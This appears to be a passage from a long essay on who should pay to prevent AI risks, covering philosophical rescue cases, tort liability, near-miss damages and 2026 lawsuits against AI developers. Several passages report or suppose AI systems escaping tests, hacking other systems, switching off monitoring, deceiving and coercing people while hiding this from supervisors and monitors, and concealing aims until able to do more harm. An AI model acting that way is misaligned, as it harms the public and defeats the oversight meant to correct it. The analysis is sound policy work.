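A rescuer doesn't need the victim's consent, but a valid refusal can make it wrong for her to intervene. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, imagines a man in an elevator whose enemy is sawing through the cable. A passer-by could shoot the enemy, but the man is deeply committed to non-violence and tells her not to. Many people think she has to respect his wishes, even though shooting would not wrong the enemy. If the man were asleep, she could shoot without his consent.

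Groups of victims rarely agree. Suppose 100 of the 400 villagers want everyone to leave the dam alone. Most philosophers who have considered such cases think a rescuer may act as long as some of the victims do not refuse. Parry argues for a stricter rule, on which a rescuer cannot justify harming innocent people by citing the benefit to people who have refused it. Suppose draining the reservoir would ruin the farmers' harvests, and that only protecting at least 350 people could justify this. On Parry's rule, draining it would be permissible if all 400 villagers wanted protection, but not if 100 of them refused. The refusals are less of an obstacle to making the owner pay $1 million, because he is liable and protecting the other 300 villagers easily makes that cost proportionate.

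Many people want AI companies to move faster, including patients who hope for new medicines. If they validly refused protection, a delay that harms other patients would have to be justified by the protection it gives people who had not refused. But a refusal is valid only if the person has adequate information, and enjoying a chatbot does not amount to agreeing to go without protection from a catastrophe. Bowen, in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, argues that even when a war to protect people is permissible, some beneficiaries' refusals affect how soldiers may fight it. For AI, this might favor measures that place very little burden on people who refuse protection, such as keeping tests off the internet.

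### Courts, fairness and mistakes

If anyone may charge the owner, several people may try at once. The villagers, the charity and the county could each collect $1 million from him, although he is liable for only $1 million in total. Similarly, if an AI company is liable for $500 million and ten states each order it to spend that much on a different safeguard, it would have to spend $5 billion, which is $4.5 billion more than its liability. Somebody with authority over all the claims has to add them up, which is a reason to prefer courts and regulators even when private enforcers have the facts right.

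Those who enforce the duty may have the facts wrong. On McMahan's account, a homeowner who reasonably mistakes an innocent man for his murderous twin becomes liable herself. A campaign group that persuades a court to make a harmless company pay takes a similar risk, and might owe the company something for its losses. Ferzan would disagree if the group's mistake was reasonable.

Uncertainty about whether a company is liable also reduces the liability discount. Suppose a dollar lost by a liable company counts as 25 cents, and a court is considering an order that would cost the company $100 million. If the company is certainly liable, its loss counts as $25 million. If there is a 20 percent chance that it is not liable, the expected figure rises to $40 million, because the loss of a company that is not liable counts in full.

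Whether someone has to bear a burden also depends partly on whether they were chosen fairly. Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, describes bystanders who choose Darren to carry out a rescue because they are prejudiced against people like him. Miller thinks justice does not then require Darren to do it. A wrongdoer has a weaker objection to being singled out, since he owes the cost anyway. But if four developers were equally careless and a state charged only one because the governor disliked its chief executive, that company could reasonably object that the other three paid nothing.

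The enforcer may be at fault too. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska consider an international organization whose members refuse to admit refugees but have the power to make other states admit them. The members seem to wrong the states they coerce, since they could admit the refugees themselves. Yet those states are not permitted to resist, because they also have duties to the refugees. A government that had put off regulating AI for years might be in the same position if it then required developers to pay for preventing the risks they impose. The developers could fairly call the government hypocritical, but they would still have to pay.

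### When the risk-imposer will not pay

Suppose the dam owner refuses to pay, the court will take a year, and the rains start next month. The charity has $1 million. Does it have to pay for the repairs?

Philosophers discuss this problem as "taking up the slack". In a well-known example from Peter Singer, ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults are standing beside it. Each adult should save one child, but nine of them leave. Kugelberg and Stemplowska compare this with a case in which a fallen tree stops the nine from reaching the water. If a tree blocks the others, the remaining adult clearly has to save as many children as she can without unreasonable sacrifice, and it is hard to see why she may do less when the others chose to leave.

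Liam Murphy disagrees. He thinks the duty to help belongs to the group, and that each member owes only what her share would be if everybody did their part. Asking for more would make her suffer for other people's moral failings. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a blog post, replies that the people who need help should not have to suffer for those failings either, and that they would suffer much more. Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that if one adult quickly saved all ten children, the other nine would no longer have to save anybody. So what each person owes depends on what the others do. If it can fall when they do more than their share, we need a reason why it can't rise when they do less.

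The fair-share view has a strange result for the two villages. The dam owner should pay for all the repairs, so the charity's fair share of them is zero, but the charity presumably owes something toward the embankment against the flood. It would then have a weaker duty to the dam village only because someone had wronged the people there. Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some emergencies. That exception might cover a dam about to fail, but perhaps not years of spending on AI safety.

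Kugelberg and Stemplowska have an example that supports treating the villages equally. Someone uses a sick dog to infect five people with rabies, while five others catch it from an infected dog they come across by chance. The first five have been wronged, but all ten surely deserve the same chance of timely treatment. This seems right to me only as a claim about treatment. It doesn't settle who should pay the hospital.

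Miller takes a middle position. He imagines noticing a swimmer in trouble and alerting the lifeguard, who says he will help once he has finished his sandwich and beer. Miller thinks that a bystander who can swim should go in, but that this is a humanitarian duty and not a duty of justice. If she stays on the beach, the swimmer cannot claim that she wronged him. Others may force the lifeguard to go in, but in general they may not force her. Miller is unsure what to say if the lifeguard refuses and the rescue would be only a tiny burden on the bystander.

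In *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, Stemplowska defends the opposing view that people can have an enforceable duty to take up the slack. The disagreement matters more for taxpayers than for charities, because nobody is proposing to force a charity to repair the dam. If developers refuse to pay for hospitals' defenses against escaped AI agents and the government pays instead, it makes taxpayers take up the slack. On Miller's view, the government would need a further justification for this, such as the taxpayers' own interest in working hospitals.

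All these duties have a limit. A bystander need not ruin herself to meet them, and few donors could cover a $100 million safeguard, so often the most they can do is pay for the lawsuit.

Taking up the slack may also encourage people to neglect their duties. L. Jonathan Cohen worried that someone tempted to do nothing would give in more easily if he knew that more conscientious people would make up the difference. Chahboun, in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, compares the problem to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but the worst outcome is that neither does. If a foundation always pays for safeguards that a company neglects, the company saves money by neglecting them. But if the foundation refuses and the company does not give in, the public remains in danger. The foundation could reduce the temptation by paying first and then billing the company.

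### Getting the money back

Most writers agree that it would be entitled to do this. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, describes two people who could each easily save one of two drowning children. One does nothing, and the other only just manages to save both. Finley thinks the first person wrongs the rescuer as well as a child, because he has dumped his burden on her. Finley suggests that this unfairness should count toward the compensation she is owed, not as a reason for her to do less. Miller likewise thinks the swimmer who stands in for the lifeguard can demand compensation from him.

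If the charity had the $1 million for repairs and the law let it recover that money, it might do better to repair the dam before suing. It would spend $1.05 million and, with an even chance of winning, expect to get back $500,000. Its expected cost would be the same $550,000 as if it sued first, but the village would be safe in the meantime.

A bystander may also owe more if he has a chance of recovering his costs. The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland imagine that Bob can save a child from an avalanche only by diverting it onto a house that contains most of his savings. They think he is permitted to refuse if he knows that nobody will compensate him. By the same reasoning, he would have a much weaker excuse if he could recover the loss from someone else.

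But bystanders cannot buy every kind of prevention. A foundation can pay for a hospital's defenses, but it cannot monitor a developer's agents without the developer's cooperation. It could offer to pay the developer to monitor them, but then it would be paying a wrongdoer to stop.

### The mudslide cases

The five-step argument assumes that nobody is liable for the costs of preventing a natural danger. That may be false if people can become liable by failing to help. In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Barry and Øverland defend Force Implication, the principle that if affluent people have stringent duties not to contribute to harming the poor, then those who breach these duties are liable to defensive force on behalf of the poor. The principle does not cover people who merely fail to help.

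Burri and Christie, in *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*, argue that it should cover them too, if they are culpable. They use two cases in which a mudslide threatens a village:

- In the first, two villagers will die unless you run to the village and warn them.
- In the second, the mudslide will kill two villagers only if you cross a certain passage right away instead of waiting.

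You have to warn the villagers even if it means missing a movie date, but not if it means risking your life. If going ahead would contribute to harm, most philosophers think you have to wait even if a murderer is chasing you and will catch you. So you may have to sacrifice more to comply with a duty not to contribute to harm than with a duty to assist.

Burri and Christie argue that someone who culpably breaches a duty to assist is liable to the same costs as someone who culpably breaches a duty not to harm, as long as those costs are necessary and proportionate. They extend this even to being killed. In their view, duties to assist are limited because people need room to live their own lives. A duty never to kill anyone leaves most lives open to you, while a duty to prevent every premature death would take over your life. But suppose you could save the villagers by missing a movie, and you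 culpably refuse. If others then impose a large cost on you to save them, this doesn't threaten your freedom, because you could have avoided the cost by missing the movie.

Philosophers disagree about how much harm a person becomes liable to bear by refusing to rescue someone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally refuses to pull a drowning man out of a river because she does not want to get her shoes wet. He can save himself only by knocking her into the water, where piranhas will eat one of her fingers. Several philosophers think she is liable to lose the finger, although she initially had no duty to give it up. Adil Haque thinks she is liable only to the cost her original duty required, which was getting her shoes wet.

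Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, replies that people who contribute to harm "give rise to cost". The victim would have been fine without them, whereas the man would still be drowning if Sally had not been there. In Barry's example, a motorist has neglected to check her brakes and her car is now out of control. He thinks that you may kill her if this is the only way to stop the car from permanently disfiguring you, but that you may not kill a bystander who negligently failed to warn you about the car, even to save your life.

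This is good evidence for some difference between harming and failing to help, since both people are negligent and the bystander's victim has more at stake. It is weaker evidence about financial costs. Barry agrees that others may impose significant costs on people who culpably fail to help. He also accepts that if someone has a responsibility to bear a cost to help a person in severe need but won't, others can make her bear it without wronging her. So the two sides disagree only about how much more she can be made to bear.

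### Charging people for a flood

Suppose 1,000 affluent people each ought to give $1,000 toward the embankment against the flood, and none has an excuse for refusing. Barry, Haque, and Burri and Christie could all agree that charging these people $1,000 each would not wrong them. Now suppose they delay so long that the embankment costs $3 million. Burri and Christie could accept charging each of them $3,000. Barry would also allow a charge of more than $1,000, because he thinks the duties of people who culpably fail to help can grow over time. Haque would not allow more than $1,000.

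This reduces the moral contrast between the two villages. Here is how it affects the original $1 million, if collecting it costs the charity $50,000 in every case. The weights are invented:

| Who pays the $1 million | Weight of each dollar they lose | Total cost after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Dam owner | 0.25 | $300,000 |
| People who refused to help, if they are as liable as the owner | 0.25 | $300,000 |
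| People who refused to help, if they are less liable | 0.50 | $550,000 |
| People who are not liable | 1.00 | $1.05 million |

If Burri and Christie are right, equally culpable people can be equally liable for the flood and the dam, so the discount gives a donor no reason to prefer the dam village. If Barry is right, some contrast between the two cases remains, but it is smaller than it would be if nobody were liable for the flood.

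Some of it may remain because affluent people are often less culpable than a careless company. Burri and Christie accept that it can be hard to know how much we ought to give, and that genuine difficulties of this kind tend to excuse people. A company can much more easily know that it should not ignore reports of escaped AI agents. People who already give their share are not liable on this view.

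Miller would object to an earlier step in the argument. He thinks an enforceable duty of rescue normally depends on being physically close to the victim. He also thinks that when many people could help, someone has to divide the responsibility fairly before any one of them owes a particular share. If he is right, a person who ignores distant poverty may not have breached an enforceable duty, at least until a government assigns her a share, for example through taxes.

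Thomas Pogge, by contrast, argues that affluent people help impose unjust international rules that foreseeably worsen poverty. If he is right, many of them are contributing to harm, and even Barry would allow others to impose large costs on them. Holly Lawford-Smith objects that an individual hardly ever makes a difference to such rules. Barry answers with a case like that of the helpers at the bathtub. Ten people separately dump waste in a river and poison a woman downstream, although the waste from any five would have killed her. Each of them still seems responsible. On this view, if unjust rules kept a malaria victim too poor to buy a net, people who helped impose those rules may be liable to bear costs even though the death had a natural cause.

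### Whether anyone can collect

None of this helps a charity that has no way to collect the money. Burri and Christie think that violence against affluent people would be futile or backfire, and so would wrong its victims. They doubt that even non-violent measures could end poverty without institutional reform, which would need the cooperation of affluent countries. The people who owe the money therefore largely control the institutions that would have to collect it. AI companies have political influence too, but a court can order one of them to pay without the cooperation of the others.

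The law also makes it easier to sue the dam village than bystanders, since tort law contains no general duty to rescue. Some states have "Bad Samaritan" laws against ignoring people in danger, but a charity could hardly use them to fund an embankment. Even if it could sue everyone who refused to contribute, it would lose money if each case cost $5,000 and brought in $1,000.

A tax avoids this problem because a government can collect from everybody at once, although it also charges people who have already given their share. The charity's best substitute for a lawsuit on behalf of the flood village is therefore still to lobby for public money. Protecting the dam village costs the charity less than protecting the flood village only if suing the dam's owner is cheaper or more likely to work than persuading the government.

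## Lawsuits that make developers pay before or after harm

After the dam breaks, survivors can sue its owner for damages. Before it breaks, the county or a villager can ask a court to order repairs. Only the order directly makes the owner pay for prevention, but the prospect of damages may also persuade him to make repairs if he thinks they would cost him less. AI developers face both kinds of lawsuit, and two of the most ambitious requests for orders reached a San Francisco court in November 2026.

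### Negligence and strict liability for AI

Negligence depends on what counts as reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to cut a test off from the internet, removing a 1 in 50 chance that its agents do $500 million of damage. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $10 million, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. If the same precaution cost $15 million, skipping it would not be negligent, and the victims would bear the loss if the agents escaped. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the damage in both cases.

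Courts rarely have the numbers for this calculation. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts instead look at statutes, expert opinion and industry practice. A developer that ignores safety practices its competitors follow is likely to lose. If all the developers are careless in the same way, the claimant's case is harder but can still succeed. In 1932, Hand held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, even though few tugboat companies supplied them.

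Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three accidents for which a developer might already be liable. In the first, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test and damages millions of machines. The example was published in May 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm with a model that its developer released without adequate safeguards.

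The third case is the hardest for claimants because somebody else chose to cause the harm. Courts usually do not hold a defendant liable for misuse it could not have foreseen. AI developers have warned about misuse so often that they would struggle to call it unforeseeable, but some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI is using a similar defense against three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has replied that OpenAI cannot use the constitutional right to free speech as a defense.

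Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because many states have stricter rules for defective products than for ordinary negligence. American courts have mostly said that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical one. Even if courts start treating software as a product, product rules may not cover models that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not sold.

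The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person hurt by a defective product must prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one once she shows that it is likely. The new directive no longer lets member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from the same defect.

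The directive still has large gaps. In most cases, manufacturers have a defense if the scientific knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect, which may often be true of AI. Only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial losses, so a company in Hugging Face's position would get nothing. Individuals can also claim only after someone has suffered harm.

American courts also impose strict liability on a few activities that they consider abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in a town. They seldom add activities to this group, but Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing frontier models could conceivably qualify, because only a handful of companies do it and the risks may be unusually large.

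### Which rule suits AI better

Negligence law excuses the careful driver, as Ferzan and Quong would, while strict liability makes her pay, as Frowe would. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defense of a negligence standard for AI, partly because it takes better account of benefits that the developer doesn't get paid for.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $10 million, give other people $30 million of benefits for free, and do $20 million of expected harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Overall, the release would be worth $20 million. But a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million on it, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, the developer would pay nothing for the harm and would release the model.

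Negligence can lead to the opposite mistake. If the free benefits were only $5 million, the release would do $5 million more harm than good, but a careful developer would still make a $10 million profit. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that governments should make developers pay for harm and reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the first example, a subsidy of just over $10 million would get the model released under strict liability. This arrangement is better if governments will pay for the right benefits, but Ramakrishnan's worry remains if they won't.

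Weil has another argument that seems stronger for frontier AI. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so the most valuable precautions may be ones that nobody has invented. If $50 million of research would find a way to halve $200 million of expected harm, a strictly liable developer would save $100 million in expected liability by doing the research. A developer that pays only for negligence would save nothing, because no court would call it careless for failing to discover a new technique. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability gives developers an especially clear reason to go beyond the required precautions.

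Strict liability also spares judges from deciding what reasonable care means in a field they do not understand. Ramakrishnan would address part of this problem by borrowing a rule about malfunctions from product liability law. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, such as breaking into bank accounts, the claimant could take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. He would also let people recover for economic or emotional injuries when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer. This would help hacking victims, who often lose money without being physically injured.

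### Filling gaps or leading

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should support regulation, which they would choose if they could have only one. Lawsuits can help until there is enough regulation, and after that they can still catch mistakes that regulators miss. A court can consider what care was reasonable in a particular case without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts in many states than one national agency.

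They doubt that lawsuits can do much more than this. A woman whose bank password is stolen may never find out that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. A case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most cases settle, so few create rules that other developers can learn from. A developer also has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond what it could pay.

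Weil accepts that judges alone would move too slowly, and wants legislatures to write the liability rules in advance. He thinks companies change their behavior when they expect to have to pay, so the rules could work before anyone had won a case. He points out that regulators also have to estimate risks, and that they have to do it before anything has gone wrong and with less knowledge of the models than the developers have.

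Weil concedes that some harms have no suitable defendant. In his example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by taking less care and releasing a system that hurts people. Meta helped bring this about, but no court would make it pay. Weil also wants legislatures to require developers to carry insurance, which he calls "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation, so the two sides are closer than they appear. They disagree more sharply about whether damages can do anything about catastrophes.

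### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes charging a developer for the risk of a catastrophe when the same danger causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. At that point, the developer can still pay. It would owe compensation for the accident, plus punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When too few people volunteer, it deceives and coerces others into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from the AI system that is meant to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also decides that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred participants, so each receives another $20 million.

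This award makes the developer pay for only part of the risk, because it pays nothing unless there is a near miss. If the chance of a near miss was 1 in 10, the developer's expected payment would be $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. To charge it for the whole risk, the court would have to divide by that chance:

award = (chance of catastrophe × its cost) ÷ chance of a near miss

For example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of $100 million. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, the award should be $10 billion. A developer with a 1 in 100 chance of paying $10 billion has the same reason to be careful as one with an expected loss of $100 million. This simplified formula assumes that every near miss leads to a successful lawsuit. If only half do, the award has to double.

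The incentive also works properly only if the precautions that prevent near misses make catastrophes less likely to a similar degree, and Weil admits that they might not. A developer might, for instance, train its model to stop making embarrassing small mistakes without changing whatever would lead it to do something terrible. Here is what the developer in the example would expect to pay after taking different precautions:

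| What the precaution does | Actual expected loss from catastrophe | Expected payment if the award stays at $10 billion | Expected payment if the court recalculates the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Halves both risks | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Halves near misses only | $100 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Halves catastrophes only | $50 million | $100 million | $50 million |

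If the court always uses the same award, the developer saves $50 million by preventing only near misses, even though the risk of catastrophe is unchanged, and saves nothing by preventing only catastrophes. A court could fix both problems by recalculating the award, but it would need to know how the precaution had affected each risk. Weil's condition matters because courts usually won't know this.

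Weil also concedes that his scheme works badly if near misses are rare. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 10,000, the award in the example would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. He sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare, and the break-ins of 2026 support him, since AI agents misbehaved seriously without causing a disaster. But the break-ins may be a poor guide to the worst risks, because a misaligned system could, as he notes in discussing the clinical trial, hide its aims until it was able to do much more harm, and if it succeeded in hiding them it would produce no near misses.

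Another objection is that a jury could not accurately estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if nobody writes it down, and that a jury would at least have seen how a particular system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but the jury's errors would still matter. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, and a jury is as likely to set it ten times too high as ten times too low. The award would be either $100 billion or $1 billion, an average of $50.5 billion. If the developer could pay only $20 billion, the average payment would be $10.5 billion, which is close to the right amount only by coincidence.

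The most serious objection is that developers would have a reason to hide near misses. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, although everyone else depends on them to do it. Under Weil's scheme, a search like Anthropic's scan of 481 million records could produce the evidence for a $10 billion award. The court could double the award to make up for hidden near misses, but this would also double what the developer gains by hiding the next one.

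Weil does not answer this objection directly. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because an insurer would want to know about a developer's risks before covering them. Ramakrishnan thinks no change in the liability rules can solve the problem, and that government bodies or neutral experts have to check that developers are investigating properly. He seems right, at least as long as developers hold nearly all the evidence.

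American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which claimants could rarely prove after an AI accident. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. The U.S. Constitution is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, but in the clinical trial they are 200 times as large. In 2007 it added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. Weil could cite a 1993 decision in which the court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But a legislature cannot overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution, so Weil's proposal may need a more sympathetic court as well as a new statute.

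### Orders to remove a danger

A court can also issue an injunction before anybody is hurt. Judges usually ask whether the claimant faces harm that money could not repair, and whether that harm outweighs the burden of the order on the defendant and the public. Before granting a temporary injunction while the case continues, they also ask whether the claimant is likely to win. Money could not repair a catastrophe that killed a million people, so in AI cases the difficult question is how likely the harm is.

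Public nuisance is one of the main grounds for such an order. It means interfering with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean water or a clear road. A government can sue over a public nuisance without finding an injured person to bring the case. If it wins, the court can order abatement, as with the dam.

The best precedent for charging companies this way is *People v. ConAgra*, a California case about old lead paint that was poisoning children in houses. Santa Clara County sued several paint makers in 2000, and nine other cities and counties joined it. In 2014 a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for finding and removing lead hazards in homes. In 2017 an appeals court upheld most of the decision but limited it to homes built before 1951, because it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted lead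 paint for interiors after that. This reduced the bill to about $409 million, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million.

The fund was for preventing harm, so it gave no compensation to children the paint had already poisoned. The trial judge ordered that any money left after four years go back to the companies. The governments did not have to show whose paint was on which wall, only that each company's promotion of lead paint had been a substantial factor in creating the danger. The same rule would help a state that wanted several AI developers to pay for a hospital's defenses without knowing whose agents would attack it. But the governments did have to prove that the companies knew about the danger when they promoted the paint, a requirement Ferzan would approve of.

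Courts elsewhere have been less willing to use public nuisance in this way. Rhode Island's highest court threw out a similar verdict against paint makers in 2008, partly because the makers no longer controlled the paint when it hurt children. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court reversed a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of opioids. Lack of control would be a weak defense for a developer testing its own agents, since the developer runs the test and can stop it. The defense would be stronger if the developer had published the model for anyone to download.

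### The nonprofits' suit and California's suit

The four nonprofits that sued five frontier developers on November 12, 2026 want to block them from developing AI models, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reported. The groups are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge a business practice because it breaks some other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful:

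1. having AI systems improve themselves;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The fourth is the easiest to challenge because hacking is already a crime, though the companies will probably say they never knowingly broke into anything. No statute forbids developing superintelligence, so the second claim depends much more on the groups' argument that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. Meta declined to comment, and none of the companies had responded in court by the day after the filing.

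California's narrower suit against OpenAI followed on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also seeks civil penalties and abatement of the alleged public nuisance, and it accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards.

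California Attorney General Bonta's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), repeats the state's argument that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves". This is close to step 2 of the five-step argument, although Bonta is making a legal claim rather than a philosophical one. An abatement order could apply this principle by making OpenAI secure its own tests. If the court followed *ConAgra*, it might also make OpenAI pay into a fund for other people's defenses.

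The amount that penalties would add is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents that the state alleges counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

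OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This objection about fairness is reasonable if the state never sues the other labs, but it does not show that OpenAI's tests are safe. He also said that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on its models' misbehavior. These steps could matter more in court, because a judge has less reason to issue an injunction against a company that has already fixed the problem. The state answers that the danger continues, and cites OpenAI's admission in October that some of its agents had switched off monitoring.

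No court appears to have ruled on either suit. A case in Florida gives some idea of how quickly they may proceed. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that the state also alleges a public nuisance. OpenAI tried to have the case heard in federal court, but *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned it to state court in September. Deciding which court would hear the case therefore took about three months.

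Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, quotes the state's lawyers as saying that OpenAI and its leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast." This is not entirely fair, because a company can sincerely want a rule that also binds its competitors and still object to an order that binds it alone.

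OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models. *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause on the Friday before Florida's request, so the request cannot have caused it. The June lawsuit might have contributed, but OpenAI was also under pressure from its own researchers, whose safety concerns led it to cancel the release of another model. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

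### Standing, causation and speculative harm

A claimant needs standing, which means a sufficient stake in the case. The state of California has it automatically when it sues over a public nuisance. The nonprofits do not, because in 2004 California's voters limited private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who have lost money or property, and being at risk of extinction does not meet that test. But in 2023 the state's highest court let a medical association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. The nonprofits may be able to show that they spent money responding to AI incidents, apart from the cost of suing. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument for federal courts in 2024, so the nonprofits had good reason to choose a state court.

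Causation is less of a problem for an order than for damages, because nobody has to trace an injury to a particular model. But the claimant must persuade the judge that the order would help. If a court stopped only OpenAI, its rivals might build the same models a few months later. The nonprofits have partly avoided this objection by suing five companies at once, but developers in China could still continue.

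The companies' best defense may be that the harm is speculative, but courts have sometimes acted before anyone was hurt. In 1981 the highest court of Illinois upheld an order to close a hazardous waste site near the village of Wilsonville and remove the chemicals, after experts said they might explode or leak. The judges thought it highly probable that the site would cause substantial injury. Justice Ryan wrote separately that courts should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is very severe.

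This disagreement could decide the AI cases. Under Ryan's standard, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people might justify a fairly expensive order. But that harm is far from highly probable, so under the majority's standard the case would be weaker than the Wilsonville villagers' was. The nonprofits' most useful evidence is the warnings from the companies' own leaders, which the companies can answer by citing METR's October review of Anthropic.

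California has a much easier task. OpenAI's agents have already broken into other people's systems, so another break-in is quite likely unless the company improves its testing. The state does not have to prove anything about extinction to get an order that keeps dangerous tests off the internet.

Such an order would also be easier to justify as necessary. The nonprofits want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, so they need to show that no less restrictive measure would protect the public. Platkin LLP argues on their behalf that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". If that is true, better safeguards might not be enough. But a judge could accept the claim and still prefer to try outside monitoring first.

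### What it costs to sue

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. An injured person who sues for damages can often find a lawyer who takes a share of the award, commonly about a third, and charges nothing if the suit fails. Damages suits can therefore cost bystanders very little, and an award on the scale Weil has in mind would attract plenty of lawyers.

An injunction produces no money to share with lawyers, so nonprofits have to pay theirs or find some who will work for free. California courts can make a losing defendant pay the winner's legal fees if the suit enforced an important public right, but this does not help a group that loses. Governments have salaried lawyers and can also hire outside ones. In the lead paint case, the cities and counties promised private lawyers a share of any recovery, which California's highest court permitted as long as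 the governments' own lawyers stayed in control of the case.

A temporary injunction can be far more expensive for a nonprofit. The state does not have to post a bond, but a private claimant in California usually does before the injunction takes effect. The bond compensates the defendant if the injunction turns out to have been a mistake. If pausing a model for six months would cost its developer $1 billion, few charities could provide the bond.

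Lawsuits can also be slow. The lead paint case lasted 19 years from the first complaint to the settlement, and children went on living with the paint throughout. An AI developer could replace its models many times in that period. The threat of a long case may still improve a company's behavior before any judgment. OpenAI's promise of independent monitoring on the day California sued may be an example, unless the company was already planning it.

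Suppose a group expects to spend $5 million on a suit that has a 1 in 20 chance of making developers spend $400 million on safeguards. On average, the suit produces $20 million of safeguards, or $4 for each dollar the group spends. If a state would have won the same order anyway in half the cases where the group succeeds, the suit adds only $2 of safeguards per dollar. Losing could also set a precedent that makes later suits harder. The group might do better to help the state. If a $200,000 expert report raised the state's chance of winning by one percentage point, it would produce $4 million of safeguards on average, or $20 per dollar.

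## Regulation, insurance and market pressure

Regulators can make AI developers pay for precautions without waiting for an injured person to sue or persuading a judge that a catastrophe is likely, much as an inspector can order the owner of a neglected dam to repair it. The dam's owner pays for the repairs and for an engineer to certify them, and is fined only if he disobeys. Insurers can also charge developers for risk, and careless developers may lose customers, staff or investors.

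### What four laws make developers pay for

The United States has no general AI safety statute, but three states have passed laws on frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act also covers these developers.

| Law | Takes effect | What developers have to pay for |
|---|---|---|
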